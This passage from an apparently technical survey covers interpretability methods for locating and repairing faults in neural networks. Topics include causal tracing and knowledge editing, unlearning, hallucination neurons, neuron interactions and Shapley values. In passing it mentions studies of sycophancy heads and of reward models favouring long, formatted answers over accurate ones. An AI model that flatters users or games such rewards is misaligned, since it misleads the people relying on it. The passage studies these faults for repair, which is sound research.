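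On a test with 10,000 facts, the model edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues took ROME's results as support for their account of where the model stores facts. However, ordinary training of one layer on the new fact reached 99.6%, so success on the edited sentence alone is weak evidence that tracing had found the right place. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well, so the exact choice of layer would hardly matter.

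### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues compared tracing with editing only on averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them for each fact. If a repair should go where the model stores the fact, editing a given layer should work best for facts with a large tracing effect at that layer.

They used GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and six billion weights, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the MLP blocks around each layer, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They then used ROME to replace the fact with a false one, in separate edits at nine different layers. They scored each edit by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

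rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the false answer.

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. For many facts, tracing identified layers 1–3 or 16–20, but ROME could still change those facts by editing layer 6.

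The rewrite score is limited as a test because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% explained by layer probably reflects failure at the last layer, where ROME changes the model's output at the subject's name but no later attention can carry the change to the end of the sentence. But the result also held when Hase and colleagues scored the edits on paraphrases of the original sentence. The layer then explained only 27.9% of the variation, and tracing added just 2.4 points.

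They also considered that replacing a fact might be the wrong task, since tracing measures how the model retrieves a fact it already has. So they tried four other tasks and four editing methods: ROME, a version of ROME that spreads the change over five layers, ordinary training of one layer, and ordinary training of five layers.

| Task | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added to the explained variation in rewrite score |
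|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer although the subject is noisy | 3.2 points |

Tracing was almost useless for fact erasure, the task most like removing a fault. It helped most with fact forcing, which copies the tracing experiment by adding noise to the subject and has little practical use. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

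Hase and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the analysis on 74 facts with tracing effects concentrated in a few layers. This check addresses the possibility that most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit reaches part of them. The result also held for zero ablation, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL. The experiments cover only short factual sentences, two fairly small models and whole layers, so they do not show that the effects of single neurons are equally uninformative.

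Tracing was still of some use because it identified the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

#### Newer tests

Engineers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), which presents an editing method, traces 100 facts in each of six models and edits the neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring edits, shows that this choice can be unstable for an individual fact. Tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the sentence, though the results tended to fall in the same general region of the model.

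*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests models that fill in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right. In one model, LLaDA, the tracing effect and the success of edits had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33 because edits also worked well in many layers with small tracing effects. The paper therefore chooses its editing layers by trying edits and measuring the results.

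The high correlation for LLaDA is consistent with the findings of Hase and colleagues, because it is across layers, while their correlations are across facts at the same layer. Tracing may identify a region that is generally suitable for edits without showing which layer suits a particular fact.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing layers chosen by tracing with always editing the last three layers. On the main measures of success, generalization and side effects, tracing was better by less than half a point. On a second pair of measures, tracing scored 4.1 points higher in generalization but 2.4 points lower in avoiding side effects.

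### Why effect and editability can differ

A language model adds each layer's output to a running total, which helps explain these results. One layer can cancel what another has added, as h2 could cancel h1 in the earlier backdoor example. Suppose the model answers "Seattle" if the total is positive and "Paris" if it is negative. For the Space Needle, layer 5 adds 4 and all other layers add 0, so tracing finds a large effect for layer 5 and none for layer 8. An engineer can still edit the answer through layer 8 by changing its weights so that it adds −6 for the Space Needle, which makes the total −2 and the answer "Paris".

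Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME works by editing one layer to override information from several earlier or later layers. They summarize the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this explanation directly.

A part of the network with a large effect on a fact can still be a bad place to repair it. Suppose one neuron in layer 5 signals "in Seattle" for every landmark in the city. Switching it off would remove the location of all of them, not just the Space Needle. An experiment that measures only the effect on the Space Needle would miss this.

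An intervention tests whether a behaviour passes through a particular part of the existing network. A repair requires a small, lasting change to that part that removes the fault and affects little else. Measuring a neuron's effect on the fault does not show whether such a change exists, because that depends on whether its inputs can be used to tell faulty cases from normal ones, and on what else uses the same weights.

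### Edits at random places

If many parts of a network can override a behaviour, a successful edit to one part is weak evidence that the behaviour arose there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with an earlier method for making a language model more truthful. The method changes 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B. It uses a correlational criterion, selecting the heads whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones. It then shifts each selected head's output in the direction of its average output for true answers.

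The choice of heads appeared to matter at first. When Wang and Veitch applied the same kind of shift to 16 sets of randomly chosen heads, the selected heads did clearly better, and shifting the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

They then replaced the simple shift with one trained to make true answers more likely than false ones. Training this edit on the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training it on every head. Training it on the same random heads that had failed before often worked equally well. The selected heads had seemed better than the random ones because the simple shift used the same activation statistics as the selection, and that shift may work poorly on heads where those statistics are unclear.

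Wang and Veitch also trained edits for 24 randomly chosen heads, one head at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as training every head, although none of the five heads distinguished true from false answers particularly well. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's heads could be edited individually with the same success, but a sample of 24 leaves a wide margin of error.

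Training restricted which heads an edit could change, but the strength of the change still depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. A "single-head" edit could therefore use information from the other 31. The experiment shows that changing one head is enough to make a correction, but not that one head contains the information needed to decide when to apply it.

The result is partly good news for repair, because an engineer may not need to find the exact source of a fault. But a successful repair therefore cannot confirm the causal explanation behind it. Comparing the selected neurons with random ones is informative only if the engineer optimizes the edit equally well for both. The experiment also selected heads using a correlational score, so it does not test how well an interventional score would have done.

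### Removing a fact or blocking one route to it

An override may leave the original information in the network. In the example with layers 5 and 8, layer 5 still adds 4 for the Space Needle after the edit. If a differently worded question bypasses the change in layer 8, the old answer may return.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested whether the choice of components affects this risk. They distinguish the components that look up a fact from those that turn it into an answer. When a model processes an athlete's name, early MLP blocks add information about the athlete's sport, and later components extract it and put it into the form the sentence requires. Both groups can have large effects on the answer, but changing the extraction components may block the answer for only one way of asking the question.

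Guo and colleagues compared the effects of training different components in three models with seven to nine billion weights each. In one test, they trained a model to forget which athletes play basketball while keeping its other knowledge. They kept the number of trainable weights the same, except when they trained all MLP blocks or the whole model. They then tested the model on the facts it was trained to forget, both in the training format and as multiple-choice questions.

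| Components trained | Basketball facts recalled, training format | Basketball facts recalled, multiple choice | Other athletes' sports recalled | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0% | 76.7% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Fact-lookup MLP blocks | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
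| All MLP blocks | 0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

The danger is clearest with the components chosen by attribution patching. After training them, the model appeared to have forgotten everything when tested in the training format, but it still answered 77% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Training the whole model was much more robust than training the components chosen by either causal tracing or attribution patching. Training the fact-lookup blocks was more robust still, but only by 8.6 points over training the whole model.

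Editing random components barely removed the facts, which seems to conflict with Wang and Veitch's results. But Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for causal tracing and reused it for the random components, so tuning it separately for each might have narrowed the gap.

In another test, the researchers edited the sports that the model associated with up to 64 athletes, then retrained it on the true sports of half of them and tested it on the other half. If the edit had removed the knowledge, retraining should not have restored the answers for the untrained half. After edits guided by causal tracing, the model recovered up to 63% of the original answers, compared with about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup blocks. Edits to the whole model or to random components performed about as well as the fact-lookup edits, so the test is stronger evidence against causal tracing than for any particular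 alternative. With a different set of facts, retraining recovered no more than 7% after any of the edits.

Simple classifiers trained to read an athlete's sport from the model's activations support this explanation. After edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching had changed the model's answers, the classifiers could still read almost all the original sports from the early layers.

Editing the fact-lookup blocks gave more robust edits whether the blocks were found through correlations or interventions. For the athletes, Guo and colleagues used classifiers to select the layers in which the sport became much easier to read, a correlational method guided by earlier research on how models recall facts. For a broader set of facts, they used interventions to find first the components that directly change the answer, then the MLP blocks with the largest effect on the answer through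 those components. Causal tracing and attribution patching measure the effect on the final answer in one format, so they can favour extraction components that are easy to detect but easy to bypass.

### Neurons associated with hallucination

Two studies from 2026 apply the same questions to single neurons. Both deal with hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false information as if it were true. Both select neurons by correlation and then intervene on them, but they reach opposite conclusions.

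#### Fabricated citations

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine language models for academic references and checked each field against databases and web searches. Authors' names were wrong most often. In one of the stronger models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output:

contribution = |activation| × length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector / length of the layer's output vector

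For each field, they used a regression to find neurons that contributed more when that field was wrong. To avoid chance findings, they repeated the selection on 20 random subsets of the data and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of them. This left 30 to 224 neurons per field, out of almost 1.8 million.

They then multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by a constant while the model wrote new references. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, and a factor of 4 amplifies them. For comparison, they also switched off the same number of random neurons. The table shows how often each field was correct when they changed the neurons selected for that field.

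| Field | Neurons selected | Unchanged model | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons × 4 | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 129 | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI (a permanent identifier) | 30 | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

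Amplifying the neurons reduced accuracy in every field, which Chen and colleagues regard as the clearest evidence that the neurons cause errors. But any strong disturbance might have this effect, and Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons for comparison. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced the accuracy of authors' names to 0% and of DOIs to 2.4%, which looks more like a general breakdown than a specific increase in false titles.

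Switching the neurons off is the more relevant test for repair. It raised accuracy by more than 6 points for titles and authors, hardly changed it for DOIs, and lowered it for years and venues. Each condition used only about 100 references, so a gain of 6 points is about six references and could easily be due to chance.

The neurons were also not very specific to their fields. Switching off the title neurons raised accuracy on years to 54.5%, whereas switching off the year neurons lowered it. Switching off the year neurons also improved accuracy on author names almost as much as switching off the author neurons did.

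Chen and colleagues stress that the selected neurons did better than random ones in four of the five fields. However, switching off a few random neurons among 1.8 million lowered accuracy on titles by 16 points, which is surprising. The unchanged model is a safer comparison, and only two fields clearly improved over it.

#### Medical questions

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied four models with seven or eight billion weights on four sets of medical questions. In each model, a simple classifier could predict from one layer's activations whether the answer would be wrong. Given one wrong and one correct answer, the classifier gave the wrong one a higher risk score 77% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

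Carefully selecting neurons helped only when the classifier used fewer than about 50. In every model, a classifier using 500 random neurons did almost as well as the best classifier. The information about errors was therefore spread over many neurons, with a lot of repetition.

Vankadaru and colleagues then changed the activations of the neurons most closely associated with wrong answers and measured how much the model's output shifted. They ran this test on questions they had not used to select the neurons.

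| Measurement | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Swing from selected neurons | 0.012 | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| Swing from random neurons | 0.008 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
| Difference | 0.0042 | −0.0002 to 0.0096 |

Changing the selected neurons affected the answers barely more than changing random ones, and the difference could be due to chance. Stronger interventions did not reliably make correct answers more or less likely. In 16 comparisons, one for each combination of model and question set, targeted changes never did significantly better than the controls. Some of these comparisons included fewer than 50 wrong answers and could easily have missed a real effect, but the larger ones showed no advantage either.

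#### Comparing the two studies

The medical study gives the more precise result because it held back about 4,000 questions per model, compared with about 100 references per condition in the citation study. But its interventions were narrower. Vankadaru and colleagues changed neurons mainly in the layer where the classifier worked best, while Chen and colleagues changed neurons throughout the model. If errors arise from several layers together, changing only one may have little effect. Inventing a reference and choosing a wrong medical answer may also involve different mechanisms.

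Neither study tests interventional localization, because both selected the neurons before measuring the effects of changing them. A neuron may, like h2, correlate with an error without contributing to it. The classifier's accuracy in the medical study shows that the activations contain information about errors. This could help detect errors even if changing those neurons does not prevent them.

### Removing the influence of style from reward models

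In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) repaired reward models by holding selected neurons at fixed values, as IDNN does in classifiers. A reward model scores possible answers to a question, and developers use the scores to train language models. The fault is that the score may depend on style, so the model may prefer a long, well-formatted answer to a shorter, more accurate one.

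Shinoda and colleagues considered five features of style: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the question's wording, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, they selected the neurons whose activations had the strongest positive or negative correlation with it. They then fixed each of these neurons at its median value over 500 examples.

The justification comes from mediation analysis. Let r(x, m) be the score of answer x when the selected neurons have the values m. A normal comparison of two answers uses

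r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂))

which includes the influence of style through the selected neurons. Fixing the neurons at m* gives

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

This difference is a controlled direct effect, because the engineer chooses the neurons' value. The direct effect defined earlier instead uses the value they would naturally take for one of the two inputs. Shinoda and colleagues also tried natural values and zeros, but medians worked best.

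The causal formula guarantees that nothing passes through the selected neurons, but stylistic features such as length may still affect the score through other neurons. As with IDNN, fixing a neuron also removes any useful information it carries, so the formula cannot make up for a poor choice of neurons.

In tests on two reward models, the repair fixed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, which has two billion weights, and 0.085% in FsfairX, which has seven billion. Accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, rose slightly, from 88.96% to 89.13% for GRM and from 86.68% to 86.80% for FsfairX. When the better answer was the shorter one, FsfairX improved by only 0.09 points. Subtracting a penalty for length improved it by 7.19 points in these cases, but lowered its accuracy by 1.69 points when the better answer was longer. The neuron-level repair avoided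 this loss, largely because it changed so little.

The effects were larger when Shinoda and colleagues used the reward models to train language models. They measured how often GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, rated the trained model's answers above its own, adjusting for length.

| Language model trained | Reward model | Win rate before repair | Win rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GRM | 37.53% | 41.89% |
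| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | FsfairX | 37.78% | 39.49% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | GRM | 58.77% | 59.19% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | FsfairX | 55.32% | 57.76% |

Shinoda and colleagues note that these results are comparable to those of a 70-billion-weight reward model, which reached 40.63% with Llama and 58.98% with Gemma. Without the adjustment for length, the win rate rose in three of the four cases and fell slightly for Gemma trained with GRM. The length penalty produced higher adjusted win rates in all four cases but lower unadjusted ones.

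It is less clear that these gains came from removing the bias. The share of training pairs in which GRM scored the longer answer higher fell from 54.9% to 51.7%, as intended. For FsfairX, that share stayed at about 63% and the preference for bold text rose slightly, yet both language models trained with it improved. Shinoda and colleagues compared their method with the unchanged reward models and two corrections for length, but not with fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The improvement with FsfairX may therefore have little to do with the features used to select the neurons.

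## When neurons act jointly

Most of the methods described so far score neurons one at a time, although the repair usually changes several together. Because networks are nonlinear, the effect of changing a group of neurons can differ greatly from the sum of their separate effects. A neuron may even have no effect when changed alone and still be part of the cause of a fault.

### Two small circuits

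Suppose that two neurons, h1 and h2, both output 1 on a faulty input, and that the fault y depends on them in one of two ways:

AND circuit: y = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1)

OR circuit: y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2)

The formulas come from a small test network that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. The fault occurs in the AND circuit only if both neurons are on, and in the OR circuit if at least one is on.

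| Neurons switched off | Fault in the AND circuit | Fault in the OR circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| h1 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Let v(1) be the reduction in the fault from switching off h1, v(2) the reduction from switching off h2, and v(1,2) the reduction from switching off both. The interaction between the neurons is

interaction = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2)

This is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 in the AND circuit and 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 in the OR circuit.

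A negative interaction means that the neurons' separate effects overlap. In the AND circuit, these effects add up to 2, although the fault is only 1 unit. A single-neuron ranking puts both neurons at the top, and an engineer who changes both will remove the fault but may lose more accuracy than necessary.

The OR circuit is more dangerous because both neurons score 0, so a ranking like CARE's leaves them out. A gradient does not help, because when both neurons are on, a small change in either one leaves y at 1.

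Interactions come from curvature. If y is a smooth function and an intervention changes the two activations by δ₁ and δ₂, then

interaction = −δ₁ · δ₂ · D

where D is the average of the second derivative ∂²y/∂h1∂h2 between the old and new values. Switching neurons off is a large change, so it can produce interactions that a small adjustment of the same neurons would not.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove a similar formula in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* for one component and everything in the model that bypasses it. The two directions of activation patching differ by exactly this interaction, so they can rank components differently. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings of attention heads had a correlation of 0.996 when the paired texts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the name-completion task, where the paired texts were less similar, the correlation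 was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

### Effects that cancel on average

A neuron can also interact with the input. Suppose that a neuron h always outputs 1, that an input feature s is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, and that the fault is

y = |h − s|

The fault is 1 on every input where s is 0. Switching neuron h off removes the fault from those inputs but creates it on all the others. The average fault is 0.5 before and after, so h's average effect is zero.

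Yet h is an ideal place for a repair. If the engineer sets its bias to 0 and its incoming weight from s to 1, h always equals s and the fault disappears on every input. To find such a neuron, the engineer can average the absolute change across inputs, which gives 1 here, or measure the effect separately on faulty and correct inputs.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a medical example of the same pattern, in which drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people but prevent it in older ones.

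### Interactions in real models

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and earlier researchers had identified 26 that work together on the name-completion task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of different groups of heads with the same heads' outputs on another text, and measured on a logarithmic scale how much the model's preference for the correct name fell.

| Heads replaced | Fall in the preference for the correct name |
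|---|---|
| The 26 heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

In 860 of the 1,000 pairs of texts, replacing every head did less damage than replacing the 26 alone. The interaction between the 26 heads and the other 118 is about −2.5. The 118 help the model slightly while the 26 are working, but push it towards the wrong name once the 26 are replaced, so replacing the 118 as well improves the result.

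As a result, an engineer who tests the 118 heads in the intact model will conclude that they are useful, but they do harm after a repair that disables the 26.

Heads can also have a larger joint effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a group of eleven heads on the same task, including backup heads that become more active when others fail. Their separate effects add up to 0.67, but switching off all eleven has an effect of 1.30. For a random group of the same size, the sum roughly matched the joint effect. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), reports the ratio of ten heads' joint effect to the sum of their separate effects. The ratio was 0.96 for one form of sycophancy and between 1.27 and 1.48 for two others.

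### Causes that single tests miss

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that testing one component at a time systematically misses causes. He uses a well-known example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks shatter it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so neither passes the but-for test. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Halpern and Pearl's contingencies are one way to deal with it.

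Mueller points out that redundancy is common in trained networks, since engineers can often remove large parts of a network with little loss of performance. Single-component tests therefore probably miss many causes. They also miss some kinds of causes more than others, because some kinds of information may be more likely to have several copies in the network. For repair, this means the faults with the most redundant causes are the hardest to locate.

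Even partial redundancy can cause problems. If two neurons can each bring a third close to its maximum, switching off either one alone has a small effect, so a method that discards neurons with effects below a cut-off may discard both.

Mueller notes, however, that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expects that when several components of such a model have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each remains detectable. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls overdetermination ubiquitous in neural networks, but it uses the word to mean redundancy in general, which Mueller also considers common.

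#### Testing in both directions

Mueller recommends switching neurons on as well as off. Like patching in both directions, this reveals causes that switching off alone misses, such as the two neurons of the OR circuit. Chen and colleagues use this to classify connections. Besides AND and OR gates, they define an ADDER gate, in which the contributions add up, as in y = h1 + h2.

| Gate | Both on, switch one off | Both off, switch one on |
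|---|---|---|
| AND | Fault disappears | No change |
| OR | No change | Fault appears |
| ADDER | Fault falls | Fault rises |

A connection that matters only in the switching-off test belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only in the switching-on test belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters in both belongs to an ADDER gate. Using both tests takes about twice as many runs as using one, whereas the number of pairs of connections grows with the square of the number of connections.

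Chen and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small and checked the result by removing one or two connections from each gate. Removing two connections from an AND gate had about the same effect as removing one. Removing one from an OR gate had little effect. Removing two from an ADDER gate had a much larger effect than removing one. On the name-completion task, the OR gates mostly combined signals from heads that do the same job, while the AND gates combined signals from heads that do different jobs.

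The classification depends on how many connections the engineer keeps from each test. If one test contributes many more than the other, some ADDER connections end up in the wrong class. Chen and colleagues therefore keep equal numbers from both. This also makes the numbers of AND and OR connections equal, whatever the model's real structure.

Their analysis also explains why some searches give different answers each time. A greedy search removes connections one at a time and keeps only those whose removal matters. In the OR circuit, it may start with h1, whose removal changes nothing, and discard it. Removing h2 then does matter, so the search reports h2 as the only cause. Starting with h2 would have led it to report h1, and in either case repairing only the reported neuron leaves the fault in place.

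Testing in both directions can still fail when gates are nested. Suppose the fault occurs if h1 and h2 are both on, or if h3 and h4 are both on. If all four are on, the fault remains when any one is switched off, and if all four are off, switching on any one doesn't cause it. Both tests therefore miss all four neurons, and detecting them requires intervening on at least two at once.

### Shapley values

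The Shapley value is a way of giving each neuron a single score that takes such combinations into account. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the earnings of a group fairly among its members. Applied to a fault, it works as follows. The engineer switches off the neurons one after another in some order and records how much the fault falls at each step. A neuron's Shapley value is its average reduction over all possible orders:

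φᵢ = average of [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where S is the set of neurons that the engineer has switched off before neuron i.

For the two circuits, there are only two orders to consider.

| Order | AND circuit: h1 | AND circuit: h2 | OR circuit: h1 | OR circuit: h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 first, then h2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 first, then h1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value assigns a nonzero value to both neurons in the OR circuit, which each scored 0 when tested one at a time. It also assigns ¼ to each of the four neurons in the nested example. A neuron that never makes a difference, alone or in combination, receives 0.

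With two neurons, the value equals the neuron's own effect plus half of the interaction, which is 1 − ½ in the AND circuit and 0 + ½ in the OR circuit. Because the value is ½ in both, the engineer cannot use it to decide whether to change one neuron or both, or to predict the result of changing one. Switching off h1 alone removes all of the fault in the AND circuit and none of it in the OR circuit. To choose a repair, the engineer also needs the interaction or a direct test of the pair.

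A neuron's Shapley values can also cancel out across inputs. Its value for the fault averaged over inputs is the average of its values for the individual inputs. In the example y = |h − s|, where h is the only neuron, h has values of +1 and −1, which average to 0.

#### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the idea to large image classifiers in *Neuron Shapley*. They justified the choice with the classic result that the Shapley value is the only way to divide a network's performance among its neurons that gives nothing to neurons that never contribute, gives equal shares to interchangeable neurons, and adds up correctly across several performance measures.

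One of their networks, Inception-v3, has 17,216 filters, so trying every order or combination was out of the question. They used three shortcuts:

- They sampled random orders and averaged each filter's contribution over them, using mean ablation to switch filters off.
- They stopped working through an order once the network's performance had fallen below a threshold, and counted the contributions of all remaining filters in that order as zero. This reduced the computation almost tenfold.
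- They kept a confidence interval for each filter and stopped sampling the filters that were clearly inside or outside the top 100. This saved almost another factor of ten.

In a smaller network with 2,976 filters, adaptive sampling ranked the filters almost exactly as ordinary sampling did (correlation 0.988).

A few filters were essential. Removing the 10 with the highest values lowered the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change the accuracy.

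Ghorbani and Zou then used the method for repair. They had trained the smaller network to recognize gender from photographs of faces, and it was right for only 54.7% of black women in a test set of black women, white women, black men and white men. They calculated each filter's contribution to accuracy on this test set and removed the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy for black women rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the kind of photograph the network was trained on fell only a little.

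These figures suggest that accuracy fell for men, which Ghorbani and Zou do not discuss. They describe the four groups as equally represented, so a gain of 27.2 points for one group raises the average by 6.8 points, exactly the reported increase. But accuracy for white women also rose substantially, so accuracy for men must have fallen by about as much.

The second repair concerned adversarial attacks, in which an attacker makes tiny changes to an image so that the network misclassifies it. Ghorbani and Zou scored each filter by its contribution to the attack's success minus its contribution to accuracy on clean images. Removing the 16 highest-scoring filters reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 7 points. It also reduced the success rate of attacks designed for other networks by 37% on average. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that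 an attacker who knows about the repair can design a new attack that works.

Conductance, a gradient-based score, did worse than Neuron Shapley in both repairs. It raised average accuracy on the faces to only 88.7% after removing 105 filters, compared with 91.7% for Neuron Shapley, which removed far fewer. Against the attack, it required removing 20 filters and left accuracy on clean images at 53.2%, compared with 67% for Neuron Shapley.

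Only a comparison with removing one filter at a time tests whether interactions between filters matter. Ghorbani and Zou made this comparison for filters that help the network recognize a particular class, such as zebras, and found Neuron Shapley more effective overall. They did not make it in either repair experiment, so ranking filters by the effect of removing each one alone might have led to equally good repairs.

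Later researchers have applied Shapley values to other parts of networks and for other purposes. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) scores whole layers to decide how much of each to remove, and *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) scores neurons in networks that learn one task after another. For repair, Sun and colleagues use Shapley values in SHARPEN (2026), and Du and colleagues also use them in their repair method.

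### The cost of testing groups

Testing every pair directly is possible in a small network. The income classifier that Sun and colleagues repaired with CARE has 124 hidden neurons, which form 7,626 pairs. Scoring the neurons individually took 120 seconds, so scoring all the pairs at the same rate would take about two hours. Inception-v3, a much larger network, has 148 million pairs of filters.

Even a complete test of pairs can miss a cause. If three neurons can each produce the fault alone, switching off any two leaves it unchanged, and every pairwise interaction is zero. The engineer would have to test sets of three, and in general does not know how large the sets must be. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible sets, or about a billion for 30 neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that finding the smallest circuit behind a behaviour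 is intractable.

One alternative is to test a sample of sets and estimate the rest. *ProxySPEX* (2025) does this for 96 attention heads at a time in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. Each test takes about 1.7 seconds, so testing all 4,560 pairs would take about two hours, but testing all 2⁹⁶ sets would be impossible. The method uses the tested sets to estimate how performance depends on the combination of active heads, then uses this estimate to find the best heads to keep. It assumes that only a few interactions matter.

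### Hierarchical ablation

Another way to run fewer tests is to start with large groups and divide them, as Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) do in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*. Their candidates are the numbers that an MLP block adds to the model's state, rather than the neurons inside the block. The method replaces all the candidates in a layer with their average values and measures the share of prompts on which the outcome changes. If this share is clearly below 20%, the method discards the whole group. Otherwise it splits the group in half and tests each half, until only single candidates remain.

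If one candidate out of 1,024 has a strong effect and the rest have none, this takes 21 tests instead of 1,024. With k strong candidates among N, the number of tests grows roughly as k·log(N/k) + k.

The search works only if a strong candidate's effect is still visible when the method switches off other candidates at the same time. Sovrano and colleagues call the favourable case overtopping, in which a few strong candidates dominate their group and their effects overlap instead of cancelling. In one layer of Qwen2-7B, replacing a group of 475 candidates lowered accuracy from 100% to 1% or less on arithmetic problems the model had originally solved. Replacing a single member lowered it to 3% or less.

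To check how many strong candidates the search misses, Sovrano and colleagues also tested the candidates one by one. The search needed 2.14% as many tests and found 791 of 1,198 strong candidates, or 66%. It found 97% of those that changed the outcome on at least half of the prompts, but only 57% of those that changed it on 20% to 30%.

Recall differed far more by the kind of change, as their figures for the individual models show when added together.

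| Change in outcome | Strong candidates | Found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct arithmetic answer becomes wrong | 596 | 456 (77%) |
| Wrong arithmetic answer becomes correct | 207 | 24 (12%) |
| Harmful answer becomes safe | 376 | 310 (82%) |
| Safe answer becomes harmful | 19 | 1 (5%) |

The rows relevant to repair are those where a wrong answer becomes correct and those where a harmful answer becomes safe. The search is useful for stopping a model from giving harmful answers, but it misses most of the candidates whose removal would correct a calculation.

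A likely reason is that a large group contains both candidates that interfere with the correct answer and candidates the model needs to produce it. Suppose switching off candidate *a* corrects a wrong answer, but only while candidate *b* is working. Switching off both leaves the answer wrong, so the search discards the group and never tests *a* alone.

The search also cannot find the neurons in an OR circuit. The group that contains both h1 and h2 has a strong effect, so the method splits it. Once h1 and h2 are in different halves, neither half has any effect, and the method discards both. An engineer could recover the pair from the same tests by recording every group that has a strong effect when neither of its halves does.

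Sovrano and colleagues report that the candidates they found could correct up to 72.8% of a model's arithmetic errors. This figure counts an error as correctable if switching off at least one candidate corrects it, and different errors may require different candidates. A permanent repair has to use the same change for every input, so it would probably correct fewer errors and could also make correct answers wrong.

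### Testing every subset of a small group

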